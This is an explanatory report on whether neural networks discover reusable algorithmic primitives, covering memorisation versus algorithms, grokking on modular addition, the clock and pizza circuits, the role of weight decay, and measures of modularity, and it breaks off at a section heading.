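# Do neural networks discover algorithmic primitives on their own when their environment has stable structure?

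## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs. That procedure may be a compact, recognisable algorithm or a store of memorised answers, and it is often a mixture of the two. The question is what determines which of these a network learns, and whether regularities in the data or in an agent's surroundings lead it to learn small computational steps that it can reuse elsewhere.

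Addition shows the difference between memorizing answers and computing them. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose two networks train on 7,000 of these pairs to give the sum modulo 100 (its last two digits). One network memorizes the 7,000 answers and the other learns to add. Both score 100 per cent on the training pairs, so we can distinguish them only by testing them on the other 3,000.

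Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, deliberately produced both kinds of network. They trained 20 networks, each from a different random starting point, on a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained another 20 on the same photographs with random labels, which the networks could fit only by memorising them. By the end of training, the memorising networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new photographs, their accuracy stayed near chance, and their predictions grew more confident but agreed less and less as training went on. The networks trained on true labels largely agreed on new photographs too.

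Comparing memorisation to a lookup table slightly oversimplifies it, though. If a network stored each randomly labelled image as an independent entry, the number of passes needed to learn an image would not depend on the size of the training set. Attri and Guth found that it fell as the set grew, from roughly 59 passes for 3,125 images to 36 for 50,000 on their fitted curve. One network can also combine memorisation with a general procedure. The network in *Reason to Rote* (2025) first learned a correct procedure and then memorised the wrong answers in its training data on top of it. When the researchers restored activations from before the memorising, the network lost most of the memorised errors and its accuracy on fresh examples returned to 100 per cent.

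Testing a network on new examples can't show whether it has learned an algorithm or stored a lookup table if the table would cover every possible case. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that a program could predict every board in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and that few people would credit it with a model of the game. In such cases, one has to examine the network's internal workings to tell which it has learned.

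### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights, and once training ends they stay the same for every input. The units' outputs, called activations, change with the input.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones, and calculus supplies the gradient, which states for each weight how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

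w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over batches of examples, often many thousands of times.

An ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) builds its theory on the fact that all solutions that fit the training data have zero training error, so performance on the task cannot distinguish them. Something else must therefore favour an algorithm over a lookup table. It could be the amount and variety of the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), a tendency of training towards simple functions, or an extra term in the loss. Sometimes the change comes late, and accuracy on held-out data jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. Researchers call this grokking.

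### Agents and world models

In reinforcement learning, the data come from an agent's interaction with its environment rather than from a fixed list. The agent, such as a network that plays a game or steers a robot, observes the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a probability for each possible action. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward. The agent's regret is how far its total reward falls short of the best possible agent's.

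A world model is information inside an agent that suffices to predict how the environment responds to actions. For environments with finitely many states, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any estimate, with error no greater than a stated bound ε, of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. Li and colleagues use the term more loosely and require only a representation of the current state. A robot vacuum cleaner whose network encodes its position on a floor plan has a world model in their sense, but meets the stricter definition only if the network also encodes where each movement would take it.

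Some agents have a world model by design. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) divided an agent into a large network that learns to predict the environment and a small controller that learns to act using those predictions. A model-free agent is designed without an explicit world model or planning procedure, so if researchers find either one in a trained agent of this kind, training must have produced it.

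### Three kinds of stable structure

Stable structure is a regularity in an environment or family of tasks that stays fixed while surface details vary. The phrase covers at least three things.

An environment's transition rules can be fixed. A knight moves the same way in every game of chess, whatever the position. Richens and colleagues assume this kind of stability when they require a stationary environment, whose transition probabilities do not change over time. Rules may also be stable only locally. In Zhu's framework, they stay constant within one environment, such as a particular kitchen, but can differ in the next.

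Parts can also recur across tasks. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network on five calculations with two numbers: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). The sum *a* + *b* is both a task and a step in calculating *a*(*a* + *b*). These tasks have no environment that changes state, so there are no transition rules to learn.

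Stable structure can also mean that variables can change separately. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), networks draw a bright spot at a given horizontal and vertical position, and either coordinate can change while the other stays the same. Chess has fixed rules too, but its pieces are less free to vary in position because two of them cannot share a square. Even when variables can change separately, the training data may not include every combination, and which ones are missing matters a good deal.

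### Primitives, modules and the tools for finding them

An algorithmic primitive is a minimal computational operation that can serve as a step in many solutions. *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They include computing a distance and finding the nearest neighbour of the current city. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) discusses these operations alongside "representational" primitives, such as states and actions. Which operations count as minimal is partly a matter of choice, since finding the nearest neighbour can be split into computing distances and comparing them.

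A module is a part of a network that does one job and can be altered with little effect on other jobs. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) looks for modules among the weights, because two computations can use different weights even when they pass through the same units. A module can also be a subspace, a set of directions in the space of activations to which every unit contributes a little. A search among single units can miss a module of this kind. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) studied networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks and, in one type of network, tried to separate two tasks with no computation in common. The index of separation was 0.00 when individual units were assigned to the tasks and 0.37 when the activation space was rotated first.

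Reuse means that the same learned part does the same job in more than one task or context. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) cites an earlier example, a recurrent network in which one subnetwork is active in all tasks that require integrating evidence and another is active when the network responds.

Three tools recur in the experiments.

- A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that researchers train to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. If it works on new inputs, the activations carry that variable in an accessible form, though the network may make no use of it.
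- An ablation removes weights, units or directions, usually by setting them to zero, and measures what the network can no longer do. The strongest result is a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms task A and spares task B, and removing another part does the reverse.
- An intervention is any deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts (ablation is the bluntest form). Lippl and colleagues add a vector for "nearest neighbour" to a language model's activations and check whether the model's written reasoning then relies more on that step.

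A network has internalised a structure when its own computation encodes that structure and its behaviour depends on it, even on inputs unlike its training data. A successful probe alone is not enough to show this, and interventions also have weaknesses.

### Three claims of rising strength

To say that networks "discover algorithmic primitives" can mean any of the following.

1. The single-task claim: a network finds an algorithm for one task, a procedure that also gives right answers on inputs outside the training set.
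2. The reuse claim: a network uses one learned part in several tasks, or at several points in the same task.
3. The recombination claim: a network puts learned parts together in new arrangements and so solves tasks it has never met. Success of this kind is compositional generalisation.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. Csordás and colleagues showed the gap between the first two with a simple test. Their networks received four numbers and had to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, both modulo 100, with separate input and output units for the two sums. One adder would have been enough for both, but the networks learned addition twice. When the researchers removed the weights that the first sum needed, a feedforward network's accuracy on that sum fell to 20 per cent on average, while its accuracy on the second stayed at 94 per cent. All the networks could add, but they shared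 few weights between the two sums.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a single task may give no push towards shared parts. They treat all variables as strings of bits and measure the complexity of a function by its degree, the largest number of bits that appear multiplied together when one writes the function as a polynomial. A direct solution to a task costs its own degree. A solution that first recovers the hidden variables behind the data costs the degree of that first stage plus the degree of what follows. For one task, they prove, the direct solution never costs more. With several tasks the first stage needs building only once, and the shared solution is cheaper when

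Σᵢ (saving on task i) > d²

where *d* is the number of hidden bits and the saving is the drop in degree once the hidden variables are available. The result assumes that training minimises exactly this cost. Real training has at most a tendency in that direction, so the theorem explains why variety of tasks could matter and leaves open how much variety a given network needs.

Even when small networks can learn many tasks separately, one network of the same size may not learn them all well. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (Fehr and Torr, 2026) used 14 kinds of puzzle in which a rule transforms a row of coloured cells. Networks with 2,400 parameters, each trained on one rule, reached 98.9 per cent accuracy. A single network of the same size, trained on all the rules and told which one to apply, reached 74.0 per cent. Larger networks closed the gap, which suggests that the single small network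 lacked capacity. Sharing many parts across the rules would presumably have reduced the capacity it needed.

Networks that can reuse learned components can still fail to recombine them, even when the components are supplied separately. Liang and colleagues gave their networks a spot's horizontal and vertical coordinates already separated. Training covered every horizontal and every vertical position but left out the combinations in a square region. When asked for a spot inside that region, the networks drew several spots, pieced together from training images that shared one coordinate or the other. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that separated representations are not enough for compositional generalisation.

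It also matters whether the researchers or the network recombined the parts. Shi and colleagues extracted parts from their trained network and connected them along new pathways, without retraining, to rebuild a composite calculation. This is good evidence that the parts are real and still work when connected differently. But the researchers made the connections, and the network had already learned the composite in training, so the recombination claim needs more evidence.

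The three claims also do not build strictly on one another. Csordás and colleagues note that a network could compose its parts correctly and still keep two copies of the same part.

### Degrees of spontaneity

The more a network's designers helped it discover a structure, the less the discovery shows about networks in general. In the strict sense, a network discovers a structure spontaneously when it learns it from an ordinary training objective, without labels for the structure, a loss term that rewards it or an architecture that contains it. The double-addition networks trained under these conditions, with a generic architecture.

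Discovery is slightly less independent when regularisation or a curriculum helps the network. Regularisation adds a term to the loss that discourages some solutions, and a curriculum selects or orders the training examples. Shi and colleagues penalised the total size of the weights, which pushes a network to use fewer connections but does not specify modules. On their measure of how far each weight serves a single task, the deepest hidden block scored 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. The network still divided itself into modules, but this depended heavily on the penalty. A well-chosen set of examples can have a similar effect. Liang and colleagues got their networks to draw spots in the missing region by adding training data that tied each coordinate separately to the image.

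Designers can go further and build the structure into the architecture. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a network with a separate block for each component of the function to be learned, which is equivalent to a fully connected network with certain weights held at zero. This network learned the component functions across their whole range from partial data. The result shows how modular structure can help, but it cannot show that a network would develop that structure unaided.

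Networks get the most help when they are trained on an algorithm's intermediate steps. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) provides these steps, called "hints", along with inputs and outputs for 30 classical algorithms. The hints for quicksort, a standard sorting method, include the positions of its left and right pointers (*Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, 2023). A network that learns to predict the hints is imitating a known procedure, so it is unsurprising to find that procedure inside it afterwards. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) trained a model on inputs and outputs alone, and the model tended more towards parallel processing than the step-by-step order of the original algorithm. A network trained without hints may well learn a different algorithm from the textbook one, and an observer who looks only for the textbook version could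 wrongly conclude that the network has no algorithm.

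## How networks move from memorising to an algorithm

Researchers know more about what a trained network computes for addition modulo a prime than for any other task. The task is small enough to check completely. For the prime *p* = 97 there are 9,409 ordered pairs, and a typical experiment trains on 30 per cent of them, about 2,800, and tests on the rest. The network receives each number as one of 97 unrelated symbols. Nothing in the symbols shows that 5 comes after 4, or that counting returns to 0 after 96, so the network can learn that order only from the sums.

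*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the delayed jump in accuracy on tasks of this kind. The networks were small transformers, in which each position in a sequence of symbols collects information from the other positions, using weights, called attention, that depend on the symbols. In one run, on division modulo 97 with half of all pairs in the training set, training accuracy came close to 100 per cent within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out pairs barely moved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

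### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 had learned a four-step procedure that turns addition into rotation. A clock adds in the same way. Three hours after ten o'clock, the hour hand has rotated past twelve to one.

1. Choose a whole number *k*, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The network represents the input *a* by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a point on a circle at angle wa. It does the same for *b*.
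2. It combines the two points with the standard trigonometric identities:

 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

 This gives the angle of a + b. A full turn leaves an angle unchanged, so the reduction modulo *p* needs no step of its own.
3. It scores every candidate answer *c*:

 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For a prime *p*, this score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer.
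4. It adds up the scores for a few frequencies, Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

We can work through 3 + 5 modulo 7 by hand. With *k* = 1, each number is one seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees, further round the circle than the one before. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees (cosine −0.90, sine 0.43) and 5 is at 257.1 degrees (cosine −0.22, sine −0.97). The identities give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which correspond to 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. This is the right answer, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The candidates score as follows.

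| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With any one frequency, the right answer, 1, scores highest, but only by 0.38. Its lead grows to 1.60 with the first two frequencies together and to 3.50 with all three. The wrong candidates that score high at one frequency score low at another, so their scores cancel.

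With a larger prime, a single frequency is almost useless because some wrong candidates score nearly as high as the right answer. Nanda and colleagues give figures for the prime 113. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. A candidate that is wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but −0.56 at frequency 52. The trained network used all three of these frequencies, along with 41 and 42.

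Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network depended on this procedure. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, whereas removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. Of the 512 units in the hidden layer, 433 each closely followed a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values left accuracy unchanged. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm, each with its own three or four frequencies.

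The algorithm also appears outside transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) reports it in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and carries a state from each to the next. This network used six frequencies, and removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher. When Rangamani removed them cumulatively, accuracy was still 100 per cent after two, then fell to 87.3 per cent after three, 28.3 after four, 6.2 after five and chance after all six.

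### Clock, pizza and a common template

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the task does not determine which algorithm a network learns. They named the rotation procedure the clock and found networks that used a different procedure, which they named the pizza.

A pizza network also places its inputs on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. In the example with seven numbers, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies inside the circle in the direction 205.7 degrees. The midpoint of 0 and 1, which have the same sum modulo 7, lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 25.7 degrees. Both are on one line through the centre, and so is the midpoint of every other pair with that sum. The network has only to find out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint falls in. The score for candidate *c* becomes

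|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor is small when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. For 2 + 6 modulo 7, the first factor is only 0.22 at frequency 1 but 0.90 at frequency 2. A pizza network therefore has a second reason to use several frequencies.

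The clock algorithm multiplies a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU units (units that replace negative values with zero) can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues varied how far attention could depend on the input. Networks learned the pizza when attention was nearly constant and the clock when it was fully input-dependent. Wider networks needed more input-dependent attention to learn the clock. Since the task stayed the same, the architecture determined which of the two equally accurate algorithms a network learned.

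Many of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained used neither algorithm cleanly. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34.31 per cent placed the numbers on clear circles, compared with between 6 and 12 per cent of transformers with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyse in later work.

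Also in 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed a broader account based on group theory. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. They proposed that the network represents each element as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices combines the elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, which gives the clock. For rearrangements of five objects, a group of 120 elements known as S₅, the matrices are larger. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on cosets. In modular arithmetic, cosets are sets of numbers that share a remainder. For example, dividing the numbers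 from 0 to 5 by 3 gives the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are all versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The original theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. This works because 91 = 7 × 13, and a prime modulus can't be factored this way.

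On this account, networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the table for 3 + 5, the candidates with positive scores at frequency 1 are 0, 1 and 2. At frequency 2 they are 1, 4 and 5, and at frequency 3 they are 1, 3 and 6. Each set narrows down the answer, and 1 is the only number in all three.

The theory also predicts how many clues a network needs. If *m* frequencies are drawn at random for modulus *n*, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

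m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four random frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, both prime and composite, the number of frequencies the networks learned grew roughly logarithmically. In plain layered networks with up to four hidden layers, they could replace every unit with fitted sine waves and keep 100 per cent accuracy. With modulus 66, which is composite, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

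This is good evidence that the variants have a lot in common, but weaker evidence for a universal algorithm. In transformers, simple waves described only the first layer well, and later layers needed extra terms in a + b. McCracken and colleagues tested no groups between the extremes of modular addition and rearrangements, and they present universality across groups as a conjecture. They also cannot explain why a network with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learns every available frequency, while one with more layers or trainable inputs learns only a few. The template is also so broad that it leaves out what separates a clock from a pizza, such as the pizza's weakness on opposite inputs. More than one description of the same circuit may be correct at different levels of detail.

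### Why training leaves memorisation behind

In many of these experiments, the pressure to move from memorising to an algorithm comes from weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In simplified form the update becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · ∂L/∂w

where λ sets the strength of the decay. Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so a weight that the gradient does nothing to maintain halves in about 700 steps. Memorising is expensive under this pressure because every additional pair needs support from the weights. The rotation procedure costs the same however many pairs it has to serve.

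*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, credits Varma and colleagues with explaining grokking as a competition between memorising and the algorithm. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if training continued on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this "ungrokking". This result is hard to explain if a network always keeps the algorithm once it has learned it.

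Nanda and colleagues followed this change in one network by measuring its loss with only the five key frequencies kept in the output, and its training loss with only those five removed. Until epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network memorised and did not use the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation procedure gradually took over on the training pairs, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the remains of the memorised solution. The algorithm had formed well before this drop, but the memorised solution had interfered with its output on new pairs.

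The size of the weights also helps to explain how long the delay lasts. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, cites a result by Truong and colleagues in which the time between memorising and generalising is proportional to

(1/γ) · ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

Here γ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights, and the two norms measure the total size of the weights in the memorising and the generalising solution. Halving γ doubles the delay. If the memorising solution is no larger than the generalising one, there is no delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) give a similar explanation in *Omnigrok*. Large weights can fit the training data, but test loss is lowest at an intermediate size, so a network that starts with large weights must shrink them considerably to reach that size. By controlling the size of the weights, they produced grokking on images, language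 and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic.

Weight decay is not strictly necessary, though. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation, but the network that Power and colleagues trained on division without weight decay still generalised after close to a million steps. The difference may be due to the length of the run or to the noise from training on small batches, which Power and colleagues found helpful in other runs. With weight decay, their networks needed less than half as much data as with most of the alternatives they tried. By the standard of spontaneity set out earlier, most of the clean examples of modular addition therefore had some help from weight decay, which favours small weights but does not specify the use of circles.

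The loss also pushes the network towards an algorithm. The usual loss for choosing among candidates keeps falling as the margin (the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer) grows, even after every training answer is correct. If the weights cannot grow freely, the network can widen its margin only by using them more efficiently. McCracken and colleagues cite a proof by Morwani and colleagues that, in an idealised network with one hidden layer, the solution with the largest margin uses every frequency. The table for 3 + 5 fits this result, since using all three frequencies leaves every wrong candidate equally far behind the right one. The theory explains why training would favour waves over a lookup table, but most of the networks described here use only three to eight frequencies.

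The share of data used for training matters as much as the penalty. For combining rearrangements in S₅, Power and colleagues found that when a network trained on between 25 and 30 per cent of all pairs, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent would make it take five to eight times as long. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data the delay disappears, and training and test loss fall together. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) describes a line of work built on a "critical dataset size". The competition account can explain such a threshold: the penalty for memorising rises with each pair and eventually exceeds the fixed penalty for the algorithm.

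The delay alone is not evidence that a network has learned an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They also induced it by adding irrelevant information to the inputs. They suggest it may occur in any model whose search for a solution balances error against complexity.

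### Structure before the jump, and training without a delay

If the algorithm forms before accuracy rises, it may also exist in networks whose accuracy never rises. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, trained on 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 97. In some runs, up to 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. At that level, the final networks scored 0.40 per cent on held-out pairs, below the 1 per cent expected from guessing.

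Swaroop then found that each unit's weights from the two inputs formed waves along the numbers 0 to 96. These were close to square waves, which switch between a high and a low value. A wave's phase is its position along the numbers. In units with a strong wave, the phase of the output weights almost exactly equalled the sum of the phases for the two inputs, as addition by rotation requires. Swaroop read off each unit's frequency and phases and built a new network from them, using ideal waves in place of the trained weights. Reconstructions of the networks that had scored 0.40 per cent averaged 95.8 per cent.

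The same procedure worked on networks that had only just memorised their data. When training accuracy first reached 99 per cent on clean labels, the networks themselves scored zero on held-out pairs, while their reconstructions scored 85 per cent. A reconstruction from random weights did no better than guessing, so the procedure alone does not produce the result.

These results don't show that the early networks could already add, because the reconstructions relied on knowledge of the finished algorithm. Swaroop supplied the ideal shape of the waves, gave them all the same height and removed the biases (the constant terms in each unit). When the reconstructions of the early networks kept the learned heights and biases, they scored between 37 and 63 per cent, compared with 67 to 86 per cent for the idealised ones. The method also failed on networks with tanh units, a smoother alternative to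 ReLU. These networks scored 99.6 per cent, but their reconstructions scored 0.8 per cent because their phases follow a slightly different rule. Swaroop does show that the weights contain most of the information needed for the algorithm long before the network's answers depend on it, so in this report's terms the structure is present but not yet internalised.

Nanda and colleagues place the start of the algorithm slightly later, after memorisation rather than during it. The two results may be compatible, because rebuilding every unit at full strength would reveal phases that are correct but still too faint to affect the output, while the loss Nanda and colleagues measured would not. The two studies also used different architectures.

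Yildirim tried to remove the delay by changing the architecture before training. The task was addition modulo 113, with 30 per cent of the pairs used for training. One change forced the vectors passed between the layers of a transformer to have length 1, so that only their direction could carry information, and bounded the output scores. Over ten runs, a standard transformer took 54,160 epochs on average to generalise. The constrained one took 2,400 with weight decay and 2,480 without it. Its training and test accuracy rose together, with no separate phase of memorising. In a separate experiment, fixing attention so that every position received the same weight also removed the delay.

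Both kinds of network still relied on a few frequencies. Keeping only the five strongest preserved over 99 per cent accuracy in the successful runs, so the constraint led to a familiar type of solution sooner. Yildirim attributes the delay partly to the freedom of standard transformers to form "fragmented" solutions such as the pizza. That part of the explanation is doubtful, because Zhong and colleagues found that constant attention favours the pizza, and constant attention is one of the two changes that removed the delay. A clock and a pizza should both pass the five-frequency test, so passing it does not show which one these networks learned.

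On S₅, where the order of the two rearrangements matters, standard transformers generalised in eight runs out of ten. Those with the length constraint reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs but failed to generalise in all ten runs within 100,000 epochs. A constraint suited to circles speeds up learning when the task has a circular structure and appears to hinder it otherwise. Yildirim could choose a helpful constraint for addition because earlier researchers had already found what networks learn on that task.

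### What carries over to messier environments

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case. The task is exact, since every pair of inputs has one correct answer. It is also closed, with inputs and outputs drawn from the same 97 symbols, and the training data can cover a large share of all possible pairs. Finally, it is completely symmetric, because raising *a* by one and lowering *b* by one leaves the answer unchanged for every pair.

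Modular arithmetic uses a closed set of symbols, which makes generalising easier than the word "algorithm" suggests. When a network sees 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 97, each number appears as the first term in about 29 training pairs. The held-out pairs are scattered at random over the table, and they are new combinations of symbols that the network has seen many times in training. The networks that had to draw spots at given coordinates failed a harder test, in which an entire square of combinations was missing from training. A network trained modulo 97 also cannot handle a ninety-eighth symbol, because it has no trained representation for it, whereas a person who understands the rule could extend it to any modulus.

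Networks also need symmetry, but less strictly. Power and colleagues compared many operations modulo 97 and found that less symmetric ones tended to need more data. Their networks never generalised on x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table, and only memorised the training examples. That operation is as exact and stable as addition. So besides being fixed, a rule must have a compact form that this architecture can reach with this kind of training. However, the networks did learn an operation that divides when *y* is odd and subtracts when *y* is even, so a task need not follow a single symmetry throughout.

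In Swaroop's experiments, final accuracy on held-out pairs fell to 92.7 per cent when 5 per cent of the training pairs had wrong labels, to 55.2 per cent when 10 per cent did, and to 20.7 per cent when 15 per cent did. The reconstructions stayed above 99 per cent at all three levels. The wrong labels did far more to stop the networks from using the structure than to stop them from encoding it in their weights. Environments with noisy feedback may therefore produce networks with partly formed algorithms that performance tests cannot detect, although this experiment covers only one task and one small architecture.

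The general mechanism seems most likely to carry over to other tasks. A regularity in the data makes a short procedure possible, and with enough examples that procedure becomes more efficient than memorising. A preference for small weights or wide margins then pushes training towards it. None of this depends on primes or circles. But the mechanism doesn't predict which procedure a network will learn, and even here the outcome varied with attention, width and the random starting weights. The evidence from richer data is also weaker. Liu and colleagues could produce the delay on images and language, but the delay alone doesn't show that a network has learned an algorithm. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to decode one small network, on a task whose mathematics they already knew. Pre-trained language models also develop wave-like features for arithmetic, but arithmetic has exact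 rules too.

Results on modular addition strongly support the claim that a network can find an algorithm for a single task from examples alone, usually with help from weight decay. They provide almost no evidence for or against the claims about reuse and recombination. The network applies the same kind of rotation at several frequencies, but it has only one task, so it gains nothing from keeping the rotation separate for use elsewhere.

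## What makes a network divide into modules

Unlike modular addition, some tasks have parts that a network could handle separately, such as judging the left and right halves of an image. Some networks divide along these lines, and others process the parts together. To find out why, we first need to tell whether a network has divided, but the two common measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Measuring modules by wiring and by damage

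The first measure looks only at wiring. It treats the network as a graph, with units as nodes and connections as links, and sorts the nodes into groups. Newman's Q, named after the physicist Mark Newman, is the share of links that fall inside the groups minus the share we would expect from random wiring:

Q = Σₛ [lₛ/m − (dₛ/2m)²]

Here *m* is the number of links in the whole graph, lₛ is the number inside group *s*, and dₛ is the sum of the link counts of each node in the group. Researchers usually report Q for the division that maximizes it.

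Suppose nodes A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and one link joins C to D. Each triangle contains three of the seven links, and its nodes have two, two and three links, so dₛ is 7. The two triangles give Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. If we move C into the other group, Q falls to 0.12. If we instead keep the triangles as the groups and add two links between them (A to F and B to E), Q falls to 0.17.

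The second measure is double dissociation, the ablation test described earlier. We have to know the tasks in advance to use it, whereas we can compute Q from the wiring alone.

Another graph of six nodes shows that a network can have a perfect double dissociation without modular wiring. The network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and has to output both. Its two hidden units compute u = x + y and v = x − y, and the outputs recover x = (u + v)/2 and y = (u − v)/2. Each hidden unit has links to both inputs and both outputs, and no division of this graph gives a Q above 0. Removing either hidden unit damages both outputs. But if we set the sum u + v to zero and leave the difference u − v alone, the network loses *x* and still outputs *y* correctly. If we instead set the difference to zero and leave the sum alone, it loses *y* and still outputs *x* correctly.

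Conversely, two groups of units can have few links between them while both do a bit of every task. Béna (2026), in *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence*, imposed modular wiring on networks and found that the groups specialised only when resources were limited and the environment had separable parts. In another set of experiments, a penalty on long connections produced modular wiring, but Béna again found no specialisation.

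Wiring and function can also change at different speeds. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks that learned a working-memory task. In the half of the trials that ended with clearly separate structures, the units' activity split into groups within the first 300 training steps. The weights separated more gradually, so a researcher who looked only at them would have dated the division too late.

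### Modules in subspaces and subnetworks

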